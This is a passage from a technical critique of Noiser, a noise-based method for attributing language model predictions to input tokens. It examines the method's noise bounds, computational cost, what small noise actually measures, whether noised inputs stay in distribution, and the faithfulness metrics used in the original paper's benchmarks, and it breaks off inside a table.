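It also matters whether the search uses one noise vector or repeats for all ten. Suppose the limit for "LeBron" ranges from 0.012 to 0.031, depending on the vector. A search with one vector could return any of these limits, so two runs on the same prompt might use noise scales that differ by a factor of more than two. If k_min is the smallest limit over all tokens and all ten vectors, it will be 0.012 or less, and the answer should stay the same under every one of those vectors. Repeating the search for all ten fits the claim of a guarantee better, but it takes ten times as much computation.

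Ghasemi Madani and colleagues document command-line options for their code, but none sets the search range or the number of noise vectors. One option, "norm", applies only to Noiser. They say it normalises the importance scores, though the name could also refer to the norm bounds on the noise. Anyone reproducing their results should check which it controls, because scores that have been rescaled no longer equal the fall in probability.

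Some models also rescale their embeddings before the first layer, so it matters where the noise is added. Gemma 2, Google's open model and one of the families in the Noiser experiments, multiplies each embedding by the square root of its number of dimensions. The default in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* is 2,304 dimensions, so the factor is 48. Code that passes noised embeddings to the model adds the noise before this multiplication, so the noise and the embedding both grow 48-fold. In Hugging Face's version of Gemma 3, the embedding layer does the multiplication itself. Noise added to that layer's output doesn't grow, so the same k gives far less noise relative to the embedding.

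An unlimited search would correct for this by returning a k 48 times as large, but a search that stops at 1 can't always do so. If the most fragile token has a limit of 0.03 before the multiplication, its limit afterwards is 1.44. The search would return 0.999, and every token would receive about 30 per cent less noise than intended. The norm bounds don't adjust, so under the L2 rule, the noise in Gemma 2 reaches the first layer with a length of 1 if it is added after the multiplication and 48 if it is added before.

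Measuring the noise relative to the embedding would avoid the problem. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026), which tests how well a model that reuses the same layers several times withstands noise, replaces a vector v with

$$v + \rho\,\text{RMS}(v)\,z,$$

where z is a standard Gaussian noise vector and RMS(v) is the root mean square of the numbers in v, in other words their typical size. Since RMS(v) is the length of v divided by √d, the noise is about ρ times as long as the vector itself. A value of ρ = 0.5 therefore means half the length of the embedding in any model, before or after rescaling. The experiments use values from 0.03 to 10.

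Noiser could search for the largest safe ρ instead of k, which would give tokens with longer embeddings longer noise vectors. That may be fairer in models that rescale each vector to a standard size before the first layer's calculations, because those calculations depend on the size of the noise relative to the embedding. But it would change what "the same dose" means, and Ghasemi Madani and colleagues' comparison of bounds doesn't include this option.

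### How many times the model has to run

Most of the computation is in forward passes, which are single runs of the model on one input. For a prompt of 20 tokens, Noiser uses 1 pass for the original prediction and 20 × 10 = 200 for the scores. The search adds another 200 with one noise vector, or 2,000 if it repeats for all ten.

| Method | Forward passes for 20 tokens | Compared with occlusion |
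|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 21 | 1 |
| Noiser, searching with one noise vector | 401 | 19 times |
| Noiser, searching with ten noise vectors | 2,201 | 105 times |

The figure for occlusion assumes one pass for each changed token. Inseq, the attribution library that the Noiser code builds on, works this way. It uses the occlusion routine from Captum, a more general attribution library, to replace the whole embedding of one token at a time and takes the difference in output. The replacement is the unknown-word token by default, according to Inseq's maintainer. Inseq also discards the sign of the result, so a word that slightly hurts the prediction gets a positive score. In the earlier occlusion example, "professionally" would change from −0.03 to 0.03 and rank above "the", at 0.01. A fair comparison with Noiser on a single prompt should treat signs the same way for both methods.

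Longer outputs multiply the number of passes. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues' code generates one new token by default and ten for one of the datasets. If each new token needs its own attribution over everything before it, the input grows from 20 tokens for the first to 29 for the tenth. In total, the version of Noiser that uses less compute then needs 4,910 passes, and occlusion needs 255.

Running many inputs at once saves time. Occlusion can process all 21 inputs in one batch. Noiser can search on every token in parallel, but each of the ten tests depends on the result of the previous one, so the search takes at least ten rounds.

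Only the smallest limit matters, so the search could use fewer passes. After a full search on the first token, one can test each remaining token at the lowest limit found so far. If the answer doesn't change, that token can't lower k_min and needs no search. With 20 tokens in random order, only about 2.6 of the last 19 would set a new minimum on average, so the search would take about 55 passes instead of 200. This shortcut relies on the same assumption as binary search.

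Using gradients takes much less computation. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) needs token scores during training, when hundreds of passes for each example would be too slow. Its OAR-G method adds small Gaussian noise to the embeddings of all the reasoning tokens at once and measures how much the probabilities of the final answer change. A backward pass then calculates the gradients for all the embeddings together, replacing the separate tests. Multiplying each gradient by its embedding gives the scores.

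This method needs noise because without it the KL divergence, which measures the change, is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. With small noise, however, reversing the noise roughly reverses the gradient, so the sign of a score from one draw carries little information. The score's size also depends on the direction of the draw. Noiser's repeated draws reduce this dependence on chance but require far more computation.

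### Failures a user may meet

If a model gives "film" a probability of 0.31 and "movie" 0.30, almost any noise can swap them, although the swap hardly matters to the reader. If the answer changes at every noise scale the search tests, the lower end of the search range stays at 0, so k_min is 0. The second stage then adds no noise, and every token scores exactly zero. A limit based on how far the probability falls would avoid this, but someone would have to decide how large a fall to allow.

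Noise on any single token may not be enough to change a prediction. For example, if a prompt mentions basketball several times before asking for LeBron James's sport, the model may recover the answer whichever token receives noise. Every limit is then 0.999, and so is k_min. Noise at this scale satisfies the rule that the prediction must stay the same, but it is practically unbounded.

The token with the smallest limit sets the scale for all the others. The last token of the prompt is a likely candidate, because the model computes its next-word prediction at that position. If noise on "of" changed the answer at k = 0.0039, a fifth of the scale in the example, the scores would shrink by more than a factor of five. This is because small draws of noise in opposite directions have nearly opposite effects, which mostly cancel in the average. What remains shrinks roughly with the square of k, while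 the scatter between draws shrinks only in proportion to k.

The scores would therefore fall from 0.25 to about 0.010 for "LeBron", from 0.14 to 0.006 for "sport" and from 0.08 to 0.003 for "James". If single draws had varied by about 0.05 before, they would now vary by 0.01. The difference between two averages of ten draws would then have a standard error of about 0.0045, which is larger than the gap between "sport" and "James". Pairing each noise vector with its negative would cancel most of this scatter without extra passes.

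Binary search assumes that once noise has changed the answer, more noise won't restore it, which may not hold for a language model. A little noise on "LeBron" might make the model treat the name as a footballer's, while a lot of noise might leave no usable name, so the model falls back on a common sport such as basketball. If the answer is wrong between k = 0.02 and 0.10 but right at 0.5 and above, the search starts at 0.5, moves up and returns 0.999. The next smallest limit, 0.034 for "James", then becomes k_min, even though noise of that size on "LeBron" changes the answer.

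A user can catch this without running the model again, because the scoring passes already give the probability of every possible next token. The user only needs to check whether "basketball" was still the top prediction in each pass. If it wasn't, k_min is too large for at least one token. Lowering k_min until "basketball" is the top prediction in every scoring pass would establish the guarantee, but only for the noise vectors in use.

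## What the noise score measures and what an unchanged prediction shows

Noiser scores a token by the average drop in the probability of "basketball" when noise is added to that token's embedding. For small noise, this score measures something quite different from an occlusion score, although it looks like one with noise in place of deletion. A short calculation, not included in Ghasemi Madani and colleagues' paper, shows the difference.

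### Small noise measures curvature

Let p(e) be the probability of "basketball" as a function of one token's embedding e, with all other embeddings fixed. If k is small, then

$$p(e + kn) \approx p(e) + k\, g \cdot n + \frac{k^2}{2}\, n^{\top} H n.$$

Here g is the gradient, which gives the slope of the probability in each direction. H is the Hessian, a d × d table of second derivatives that describes how the slope changes as the embedding moves.

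Noise is as likely to go up a slope as down it, so the gradient term averages to zero. The curvature term does not cancel, because n and −n give it the same value. The numbers in n are independent and have a variance of 1, so only the diagonal of H contributes to the average. The expected score is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[s] \approx -\frac{k^2}{2}\,\text{tr}(H),$$

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries, or the total curvature over all d directions. The score is positive when the probability curves downwards overall, as the ground does at the top of a hill.

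If the probability were a linear function of the embedding, every token would score zero on average, no matter how steep the slope or how strongly the model relied on the token. In practice the probability is nonlinear, partly because it can't go above 1.

Take a model with two possible answers, in which the probability of "basketball" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and the logit z is a linear function of the embeddings. Let z = 3, so p = 0.953. One token, the strong one, has a weight vector w of length 2, and a weak one has a weight vector of length 0.5. In this model

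$$\mathbb{E}[s] \approx \frac{k^2}{2}\,p(1-p)(2p-1)\,\|w\|^2.$$

At k = 0.3, the expected score is about 0.0074 for the strong token and 0.0005 for the weak one. The scores rank the tokens correctly, but the strong token's score is 16 times as high, although its weight is only four times as long. If a user rescaled the two scores to add up to 100 per cent, the strong token would get 94 per cent and the weak one 6, whereas shares proportional to the lengths of the weights would be 80 and 20.

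The formula also doesn't contain the embedding e, which is the main difference from occlusion. In the earlier linear example, setting "LeBron" to zero removed three times as much of the margin as setting "sport" to zero, but the gradient for "sport" was four times as long. If the probability depends on that margin through the same curve, small noise gives "sport" 16 times the score of "LeBron", while occlusion ranks "LeBron" higher. Small-noise scores therefore behave more like the gradient-based sensitivity scores of Yin and colleagues than like a milder form of deletion.

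A real model's logit is not linear, so its curvature also raises or lowers the score. A token with almost no gradient can score highly if the logit peaks at that token's embedding. Upward curvature in some directions can also cancel downward curvature in others, so a score near zero doesn't show that the model ignores the token.

### Ten noise vectors may be too few

The gradient term cancels only on average, and in any single draw it is usually much larger than the curvature term. In the two-answer model, one draw of noise on the strong token typically moves the probability by about 0.027 in one direction or the other. These are the figures for an average of ten draws:

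| Token | Expected fall in probability | Standard error with ten draws |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (weight length 2) | 0.0074 | 0.0086 |
| Weak (weight length 0.5) | 0.0005 | 0.0021 |

Both standard errors are larger than the scores. If the two tokens receive independent noise, the weak one will outrank the strong one in about 22 per cent of runs. Reducing the standard error to half the expected score would take about 54 draws for the strong token and about 870 for the weak one, and halving k would quadruple the number of draws needed for each.

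Pairing each noise vector with its negative, as suggested earlier, cancels the slope exactly within each pair. With five pairs, the weak token outranks the strong one in fewer than one run in 200.

Another option is to score each token by the spread of the ten probabilities, which averaging discards. For small noise, their standard deviation is roughly k times the length of the gradient, or 0.027 for the strong token and 0.007 for the weak one. Ten draws estimate a standard deviation to within about 24 per cent, which is easily enough to tell these two apart. Their ratio is also 4, the same as the ratio of the weights. The standard deviation measures slope instead of curvature and can't show whether a token helped or hurt the prediction, but it uses the same forward passes.

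### Low probabilities and larger noise

The factor 2p − 1 is negative when p is below 0.5, which reverses the sign of the score. With only two answers, the top prediction always has a probability of at least 0.5, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so its top prediction can fall below that. Suppose "basketball" leads with 0.40, and noise raises or lowers the probabilities of all its rivals together. Raising the logit of "basketball" by 0.6 adds 0.149 to its probability, while lowering it by 0.6 subtracts only 0.132, so noise slightly increases the average probability. At k = 0.3, the strong token scores −0.0086 and the weak one −0.0005, so the token with more influence ranks lower.

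This reversal does not always happen. If noise raises some rivals and lowers others, the raised rivals tend to gain probability, and "basketball" loses it on average. When every answer responds to the noise independently and about equally strongly, and no single rival dominates, the expected score stays positive at any probability. A user who finds many negative scores on a prompt with an uncertain answer should suspect a reversal before concluding that the words hurt the prediction.

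Noiser increases k until the most fragile token is about to change the answer, and the small-noise approximation may not hold at that scale. In the two-answer model, a draw that lowers the strong token's logit by one standard deviation reaches the flipping point at k = 1.5. The exact expected falls at that scale are about 0.147 and 0.012, while the approximation gives 0.184 and 0.0115. The exact ratio is about 12 instead of the approximation's 16, but the approximation still ranks the tokens correctly.

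The smooth output in this example is a favourable case. If a model's output is flat near the embedding and drops suddenly further away, the curvature at the embedding does not reflect the drop.

### What an unchanged prediction can hide

Noiser relies on an unchanged prediction to keep inputs in distribution, but Ghasemi Madani and colleagues test only the faithfulness and usefulness of its scores. They do not measure how far the noise moves the inputs or the model's internal vectors from their normal distribution.

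One of their comparisons suggests that a prediction can survive very large noise. It sets k either to 1 or to k_max, the largest noise that any token in the prompt tolerated. The average faithfulness scores were 1.0871 and 1.0886, and the two settings differed by at most 0.007 for each of the six models. Most likely, in most prompts at least one token tolerated the largest noise in the search, so k_max was close to 1.

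The averages alone would be weak evidence for this, because the maximum-norm rule also averages 1.0893 with far less noise. But for individual models, its scores differ from those for k = 1 by 0.04 to 0.30, so the close match for k_max is probably not a coincidence.

Noise at k = 1 would be about 32 times as long as a GPT-J embedding. If the answer stays the same when this noise is added to a token, the model evidently doesn't need that token, but the input is still abnormal.

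A prediction can also stay the same because the noise happens to raise its score. In the two-answer model, half of all noise vectors raise the logit for "basketball". Making such a vector longer only makes the model more confident, so the answer never changes. A search that uses one of these vectors would indicate that any amount of noise can be added to the token without changing the prediction.

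The opposite error is just as easy to find, because ordinary text often changes the answer. Zhang and Nanda give the example of replacing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in", which changes the correct answer from Paris to Rome. Changing less informative words can have the same effect. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives two prompts, both good English, that begin "The house at the end of the street was". The model predicts "quiet" if the next word is "very" and "a" if it is "in".

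| Change to the prompt | Same prediction? | Ordinary input? |
|---|---|---|
| "LeBron James" becomes another basketball player | Probably | Yes |
| "The Eiffel Tower" becomes "The Colosseum" | No | Yes |
| The question about Tesla shrinks to "did" | Yes | No |
| "The Space Needle" receives noise of three standard deviations | Often not | No |

An unchanged prediction is still some evidence, because severe damage usually changes the answer, but it is much weaker evidence than the word "guarantee" suggests.

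Grant and colleagues built a small network to show that an intervention can produce the intended output through a mechanism that natural inputs don't use. They added the average difference between classes A and B to inputs from class B, a common way to turn one class into the other. For one input, this produced a score of 0.5 in favour of class A, as intended, but all of it came from a unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class. When they projected the altered vector back among the natural vectors of class A, the effect disappeared.

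They also describe dormant changes, which have no effect in one context but alter the answer in another. In an extended version of the network, the altered vector gives class A when a separate context value is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. Without the alteration, the network doesn't choose class C until the context value reaches 1. Someone who tested only low context values would conclude that the alteration was harmless. For a language model, noise on "LeBron" might leave the prediction "basketball" unchanged but change the answer to a later question about his team.

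### Models that detect noise and still answer correctly

Similar concealment occurs in full-sized language models. In experiments by Fornasiere and colleagues, eight models with between 8 and 36 billion parameters identified which sentence had been noised. Each layer of these models contains an attention block, made up of attention heads, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. The researchers added noise to the outputs of both blocks in every layer, for every token of the chosen sentence, but not to the input embeddings.

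The table gives two limits for each model. The lower limit is the last noise level, in standard deviations, before the model could identify the noised sentence better than chance. The upper limit is the last level before the model's accuracy on easy questions, such as which of two sentences was about animals, fell below 95 per cent.

| Model | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001 | 0.004 |
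| Llama3.1-8B | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.009 | 0.04 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.14 | 0.27 |

Choosing the largest noise that preserves the answer would give a level near the upper limit, where most models detect the noise best. The upper limits also differ by a factor of nearly 70 across models, so noise that is mild for one model can severely disrupt another.

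The models could detect perturbation without a second sentence for comparison. When asked whether a single clean sentence had been perturbed, no model answered yes more than 12.6 per cent of the time. At the upper noise limit, most answered yes at least 95.9 per cent of the time, though Llama3.1-8B, Olmo3.1-32B and Gemma4-31B did less well on this task. Questions with known answers, such as whether an English sentence was in French, ruled out a general tendency to answer yes.

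This ability does not seem to require special training. The models' technical reports mention no training with such noise, and the base version of Olmo3.1-32B could locate the noised sentence before any instruction training.

The noise was also far more extensive than Noiser's, because every layer added fresh noise to a sentence of about 15 tokens. Most models still reached 90 per cent accuracy with three tokens, but the experiments did not go down to one.

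Detection is also not proof of harm. A model can tell French from English, and both are in distribution.

### Evidence that models tolerate small noise

The best argument for bounded noise is that trained models seem to suppress small disturbances. In *Interim research report*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) took the internal vector that GPT-2 small computes for the last token after its first layer and rotated it in random directions without changing its length. The model's output hardly changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, which moves the vector by about two-thirds of its own length. When they started from an artificial vector with realistic statistics, the output began to change immediately.

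The post explains this as error correction. On this view, a model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so features constantly interfere with each other a little, and the model has to ignore that interference. Random noise spreads thinly over thousands of features, so its effect on each is mostly small enough to be ignored too. The post warns that the explanation may be more trivial, for instance that GPT-2 behaves strangely away from natural vectors.

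As with the covariance-matched noise in GPT-2 XL, directions that matched the statistics of real vectors had much more effect than directions that ignored them. Noiser's noise ignores these statistics, so a model may tolerate a lot of it and still be sensitive to much smaller changes of other kinds.

Janiak and colleagues found similar flat areas, which they call stable regions, in larger models. They moved gradually from the internal vector of one prompt to that of another and measured how much the output changed. For clearly different prompts, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, changed abruptly, and then stayed close to the second's. In a test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, this change was sharper in larger models and in models trained for longer. Untrained models showed no such regions.

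The same pattern appeared in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Two of the six models in the Noiser experiments are Gemma models, so tolerance in those two may need separate evidence.

The output could stay the same even if the calculation behind it is unusual. *Activation plateaus*, a forum post from a 2025 research fellowship, is more informative here because it also measures the intermediate layers. In GPT-2 Large, each successive layer moved the vectors closer to those of one of the two original prompts. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the flat areas, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference.

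If noise on an embedding behaves in the same way, the early layers process an unusual input and the later ones work with nearly normal vectors. Whether the computation is ordinary, sense (c) of "in distribution", would then depend on the layer. This would fit Zhang and Nanda's finding that strong noise stopped a useful attention head in the first layer from working. Applying the result to noise is still an extrapolation, because these experiments moved between two real vectors, and only at the last token.

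Stable regions are less helpful for the scores themselves. In a perfectly flat region, the slope and curvature are both zero, so noise that stays inside the region gives every token a score of zero. Noise that leaves it can produce a large score, but will probably also change the prediction, which Noiser's rule is meant to prevent. Informative scores therefore have to come from the edge of the region, where the output has begun to change but the top prediction hasn't, and where a small change in k matters most.

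### Recovery from damaged text

Models can also recover from damage to the text. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in prompts, or inserted irrelevant sentences, but kept the parts needed to identify the answer. They tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science, common-sense and reading questions. They also trained small attention-only models only on undamaged number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The larger of these still continued half the sequences correctly when 40 per cent of the numbers were damaged.

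To find out where recovery happens, they restored clean internal vectors at different positions in a damaged prompt. In the first layer of the larger of the two small models, restoring a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring an undamaged one. A few layers later, the undamaged positions mattered more, and by the end nearly all the effect came from restoring the position where the model makes its prediction. The full-sized models showed the same general pattern.

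This supports the idea that later layers can compensate for a damaged token. As with masking, a low score may therefore mean that the model recovered the word from the rest of the prompt, not that it ignored the word.

The model's internal vectors still carried traces of the damage after recovery. Garg and Beck trained simple classifiers to tell damaged prompts from clean ones using only these vectors. From the earliest layers onwards, the classifiers scored between about 0.96 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing. A model can therefore give the right answer from an internal state that is easy to distinguish from a normal one.

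In their results, stronger curvature also went along with a failure to recover. They moved the internal vector in steps from its clean value to its damaged one and compared the true change in output with a straight-line prediction. A quarter of the way along, the prediction was close for all prompts. At the full distance, in the final layer, its error was about 6 to 8 times as large for prompts the model got wrong as for those it got right.

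This gives some support to a score based on curvature, but Garg and Beck measured curvature only in the direction of the damage. Noiser's score averages over all directions, most of which don't correspond to any change in wording.

### Checking the computation directly

Anyone with access to a model's weights can test for a shift instead of inferring from an unchanged prediction that none occurred. Any such test needs a baseline, because changing a word normally changes the model's activations. A reasonable baseline is the change that ordinary word swaps cause at the same position.

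**Loss on the rest of the prompt.** This check takes almost no extra compute, because each scoring pass already produces a prediction at every position. The loss for a token is −ln of the probability that the model gave it. A higher loss doesn't by itself show that the input is out of distribution. Suppose noise on "LeBron" lowers the probability of "James" as the next word from 0.90 to 0.30, which raises the loss on "James" from 0.11 to 1.20. Replacing "LeBron" with a different first name might lower the probability to 0.05, for a loss of 3.00, even in a perfectly normal sentence.

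A language model reads from left to right, so this check covers only the tokens after the noised one. For the last token, it covers only the final prediction. A normal loss also doesn't rule out a shift. Fornasiere and colleagues expected models to assign lower probability to noised sentences, but when a sentence followed a clean copy of itself, most models assigned it a higher probability with noise than without. They suspect their prompts led the models to predict an altered copy.

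**Attention patterns.** For each attention head, the user compares how the last token divides its attention with and without noise. Half the sum of the absolute differences gives the share of attention that has moved:

| Attention to | Clean prompt | Noise on "LeBron" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "LeBron" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| "James" | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| "sport" | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
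| Other tokens | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

In this invented example, the share is 0.40/2 = 0.20. If swapping in other names gives a share between 0.05 and 0.10, the noise disturbs this head more than ordinary text does. The best heads to check are those with a known function, such as the name movers Zhang and Nanda studied, because a change in their attention pattern has a clear interpretation. Heads in the first few layers are also worth checking, since they receive the noise before later layers can damp it.

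The simplest measure is the distance between the clean and noised internal vectors at each layer, divided by the typical distance after a word swap. If this ratio shrinks with depth, the model is damping the noise. A small change can still move a vector in an unnatural direction, so Grant and colleagues also take the natural vectors nearest to the altered one, find the few directions that account for at least 95 per cent of the variation among them, and measure how far the altered vector lies outside those directions.

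To compare whole sets of vectors, they use the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the vectors in one set must move to turn it into the other. They compare the result with the distance between two sets of natural vectors, since even those never match perfectly.

A classifier like Garg and Beck's is a stricter test. If it can't distinguish noised vectors from clean ones on new prompts, any remaining difference is at least hard to detect. It will almost certainly distinguish them in the first layers, so the useful result is the depth, if any, at which its accuracy falls to chance.

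**The effect of the unnatural part.** None of these distances shows whether a difference affects the model's output. To test this, Grant and colleagues outline a procedure in which the user splits the noised vector into a part that resembles nearby natural vectors and a remainder, then adds the remainder to the natural vectors. If the outputs stay the same, the remainder probably has no effect on the answer. The test is approximate and can miss a dormant change, which affects outputs only in other contexts, so the user should repeat it with different continuations of the prompt.

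## Testing whether bounded noise gives more faithful scores

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues report that Noiser is more faithful than nine other attribution methods on every model and dataset they tried. No one knows exactly which words a language model relied on, so their test perturbs the input again, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore distort the test too.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) measured how much the choice of perturbation matters. It kept the 20 per cent of words that an attribution method ranked highest, then either deleted the other words or replaced them with words from other texts. The method won a comparison if its words preserved the model's answer better than a random set of the same size. On a version of SNLI, attention weights from Llama 3.2 won 86.4 per cent of comparisons under deletion but only 42.6 per cent under replacement,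 which is worse than chance. For a Qwen model on the same task, the two tests gave nearly the same result (77.3 and 77.5 per cent).

Neither test uses normal text. In one example, "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" becomes "gorgeous seductive" under deletion and "gorgeous a seductive an" under replacement. Including the random sets was still useful, because in 18 of the 56 English deletion tests, the attribution method scored worse than random words more often than it scored better. A raw comprehensiveness or sufficiency score would not have shown this.

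### Zeroing part of an embedding

Noiser's evaluation uses a gentler disturbance, which Zhao and Aletras proposed in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*. Instead of removing the top tokens, they set some of the numbers in every token's embedding to zero, and the token's score determines how many. For a token with embedding xᵢ and a score sᵢ between 0 and 1,

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i).$$

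Here eᵢ is a list of zeros and ones, ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number, and qᵢ is the probability of keeping each number. Soft sufficiency uses qᵢ = sᵢ, so important tokens keep most of their numbers. Soft comprehensiveness uses qᵢ = 1 − sᵢ, so important tokens lose the most. Neither test requires choosing how many tokens count as "top". If "LeBron" has a score of 0.9, it keeps about 90 per cent of its numbers in the first test and about 10 per cent in the second.

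The original metrics compare the probability of a single answer. When Zhao and Shan adapted them to text generation in *ReAGent*, they found this probability too sensitive, because a language model chooses among so many tokens. They compared the whole output distributions instead, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{v}\left(\sqrt{p_v}-\sqrt{q_v}\right)^2}.$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let H₀ be the distance between the normal output and the output when every embedding is zero. Let H_keep and H_remove be the distances from the normal output in the two soft tests. Then

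$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}.$$

Higher is better for both. In this invented example, all words other than "basketball" and "football" count as one outcome:

| Input | "basketball" | "football" | Other words | Distance from normal output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Important tokens mostly kept | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.156 |
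| Important tokens mostly removed | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.451 |
| All embeddings zero | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.655 |

Soft-NS is (0.655 − 0.156)/0.655 = 0.76, and Soft-NC is 0.451/0.655 = 0.69.

Zhao and Aletras describe their metrics as more robust to distribution shifts because they avoid masking whole tokens. But a partly zeroed embedding is not the embedding of any token, so it fails condition (b) just as a noised one does. Zeroing half of its numbers moves the vector by about 71 per cent of its length, further than the L2 rule's noise would move a GPT-J embedding. Both metrics also divide by the effect of an all-zero input, which no text could produce.

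They support the soft metrics with a measure called diagnosticity, which is how often a metric rates the scores of a real attribution method above random scores. On four classification tasks, Soft-NC did this 52.9 per cent of the time and Soft-NS 46.2 per cent. The older metrics did worse, at 39.4 and 34.9 per cent. Chance would give 50 per cent, so even the better soft metric is barely informative by this standard. Alternatively, the metrics may be fine and the attribution methods no better than random. Diagnosticity can't distinguish these explanations, because it assumes that real methods are usually more faithful than random scores.

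They also tried Gaussian noise as the soft perturbation, with variances from 0.005 to 2. Zeroing worked better, and they suspect the noise was too sensitive to its standard deviation. Noiser therefore computes its scores by adding noise but is evaluated by zeroing, which at least makes the test less circular than evaluating a PGD method on sensitivity.

### Noiser's benchmark results

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested two models each from the Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. The Known dataset contains short factual prompts like the one about LeBron James. One typical LongRA prompt mentions Japan, adds an irrelevant sentence about a dream, and ends with "I was staying in the capital," which should continue with "Tokyo". For WikiBio, the model generates ten tokens to continue the opening of a Wikipedia article. For Known and LongRA, they kept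 only the prompts that a model answered correctly, which left 661 to 875 Known prompts and 140 to 209 LongRA prompts per model.

The nine rival methods are two based on attention, five based on gradients, LIME and occlusion. For each metric, the published score is the logarithm of a method's result divided by the result for random scores, so 0 means no better than random. The overall faithfulness score adds the two logarithms together. These are the averages over six models:

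| Dataset | Noiser | Next-best method |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1.81 | 0.59 (input × gradient) |
| LongRA | 5.07 | 3.01 (occlusion) |
| WikiBio | 5.58 | 3.67 (occlusion) |

If the logarithms are natural, 1.81 corresponds to a product of about 6 for the two ratios. Noiser has the highest score in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

The LongRA table appears to contain a copying error. Eight of the nine rival methods have the same score for both Gemma models to four decimal places, although one model was tested on 209 prompts and the other on 148, so at least one of these columns is presumably wrong. Leaving out both Gemma models gives 4.99 for Noiser and 2.79 for occlusion, so the error doesn't change the ranking.

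A more serious difficulty is that the lead comes almost entirely from Soft-NC. Separating the two parts gives these averages:

| Dataset | Soft-NS, Noiser | Soft-NS, occlusion | Soft-NC, Noiser | Soft-NC, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.31 | 0.27 | 1.50 | 0.19 |
| LongRA | 0.60 | 0.51 | 4.47 | 2.49 |
| WikiBio | 1.64 | 1.21 | 3.94 | 2.46 |

On Soft-NS alone, occlusion beats Noiser in 9 of the 18 combinations, including five of the six models on Known. Noiser does worse than random scores in three combinations, and its lowest result is −0.96, for Qwen2-1.5B on LongRA. Adding the logarithms of Soft-NS and Soft-NC hides these results because a high Soft-NC offsets a low Soft-NS.

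### Does the bound explain the lead?

The comparison of bounds on Known is the paper's closest test of its central claim. The average score is 1.81 with k_min, 1.72 with the L2 rule and 1.09 with no bound (k = 1), so limiting the noise does raise the score. The L2 rule scores higher than k_min on both Gemma models, by 1.72 to 1.44 on the smaller and 2.79 to 2.18 on the larger, although Ghasemi Madani and colleagues write that k_min is consistently the best choice. The L2 rule also needs no search, which saves about half of the forward passes.

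Unbounded noise scores surprisingly well. At 1.09, its score is nearly twice the average of the best rival method, and it beats all nine rivals on each of the six models. Noise at that scale would be much larger than a GPT-J embedding, so the resulting inputs would clearly be out of distribution. If Noiser scored well because its inputs stay in distribution, unbounded noise should do badly, yet it achieves about 40 per cent of Noiser's lead over input × gradient. Either noise has some other advantage for scoring tokens, or the metric partly reflects something about the scores besides faithfulness.

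### Guessing the output from half of the words

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also introduce a measure called answerability. They give the top-scored half of a prompt's words to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which acts as a judge, and ask it to predict the original model's output. The answerability rate is the share of prompts for which the judge predicts correctly. The answerability score is the sum of the chosen words' attribution scores on those prompts.

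On Known, occlusion has the higher rate (51 per cent against Noiser's 45), but Noiser has the higher score (0.44 against 0.36). Noiser's rate is higher than occlusion's on only one of the six models, Qwen2-0.5B. The gap in rates narrows to 63 against 60 per cent if the correct word only has to be among the judge's top five guesses. The abstract nevertheless states that Noiser consistently outperforms existing methods on answerability, and the conclusion makes the same claim specifically about the rate. The paper's results contradict that claim about the rate.

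The answerability score is a poor substitute for the rate because it rises when scores are concentrated on a few words. Suppose four words have scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The top half holds 70 per cent of the total. Squaring every score and rescaling raises that to 83 per cent, although the judge sees the same two words. Small noise has a similar effect because its scores grow with the square of a token's weight.

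If the published averages count failures as zero, dividing each method's score by its rate gives the average share of the total score that belongs to the top half of the words on correctly guessed prompts. This share is about 0.97 for Noiser and 0.70 for occlusion. For Noiser on Llama 3 8B it is 1.18, which is possible if the scores add up to 1 and the remaining words have negative scores.

Even the rate is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a judge of that size knows which sport LeBron James plays and can answer from his name alone, whether or not the smaller model used the name. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues themselves call answerability a measure of plausibility.

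### Comparing methods at the same average score

The soft metrics turn each attribution score directly into a probability, so the general level of the scores matters as well as their order. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, a revised version of *Grad-ELLM*, show how much this can distort a comparison. They explained Llama 3.1 8B's judgements of film reviews and counted how many words each method kept, on average, in the Soft-NS test:

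| Method | Words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
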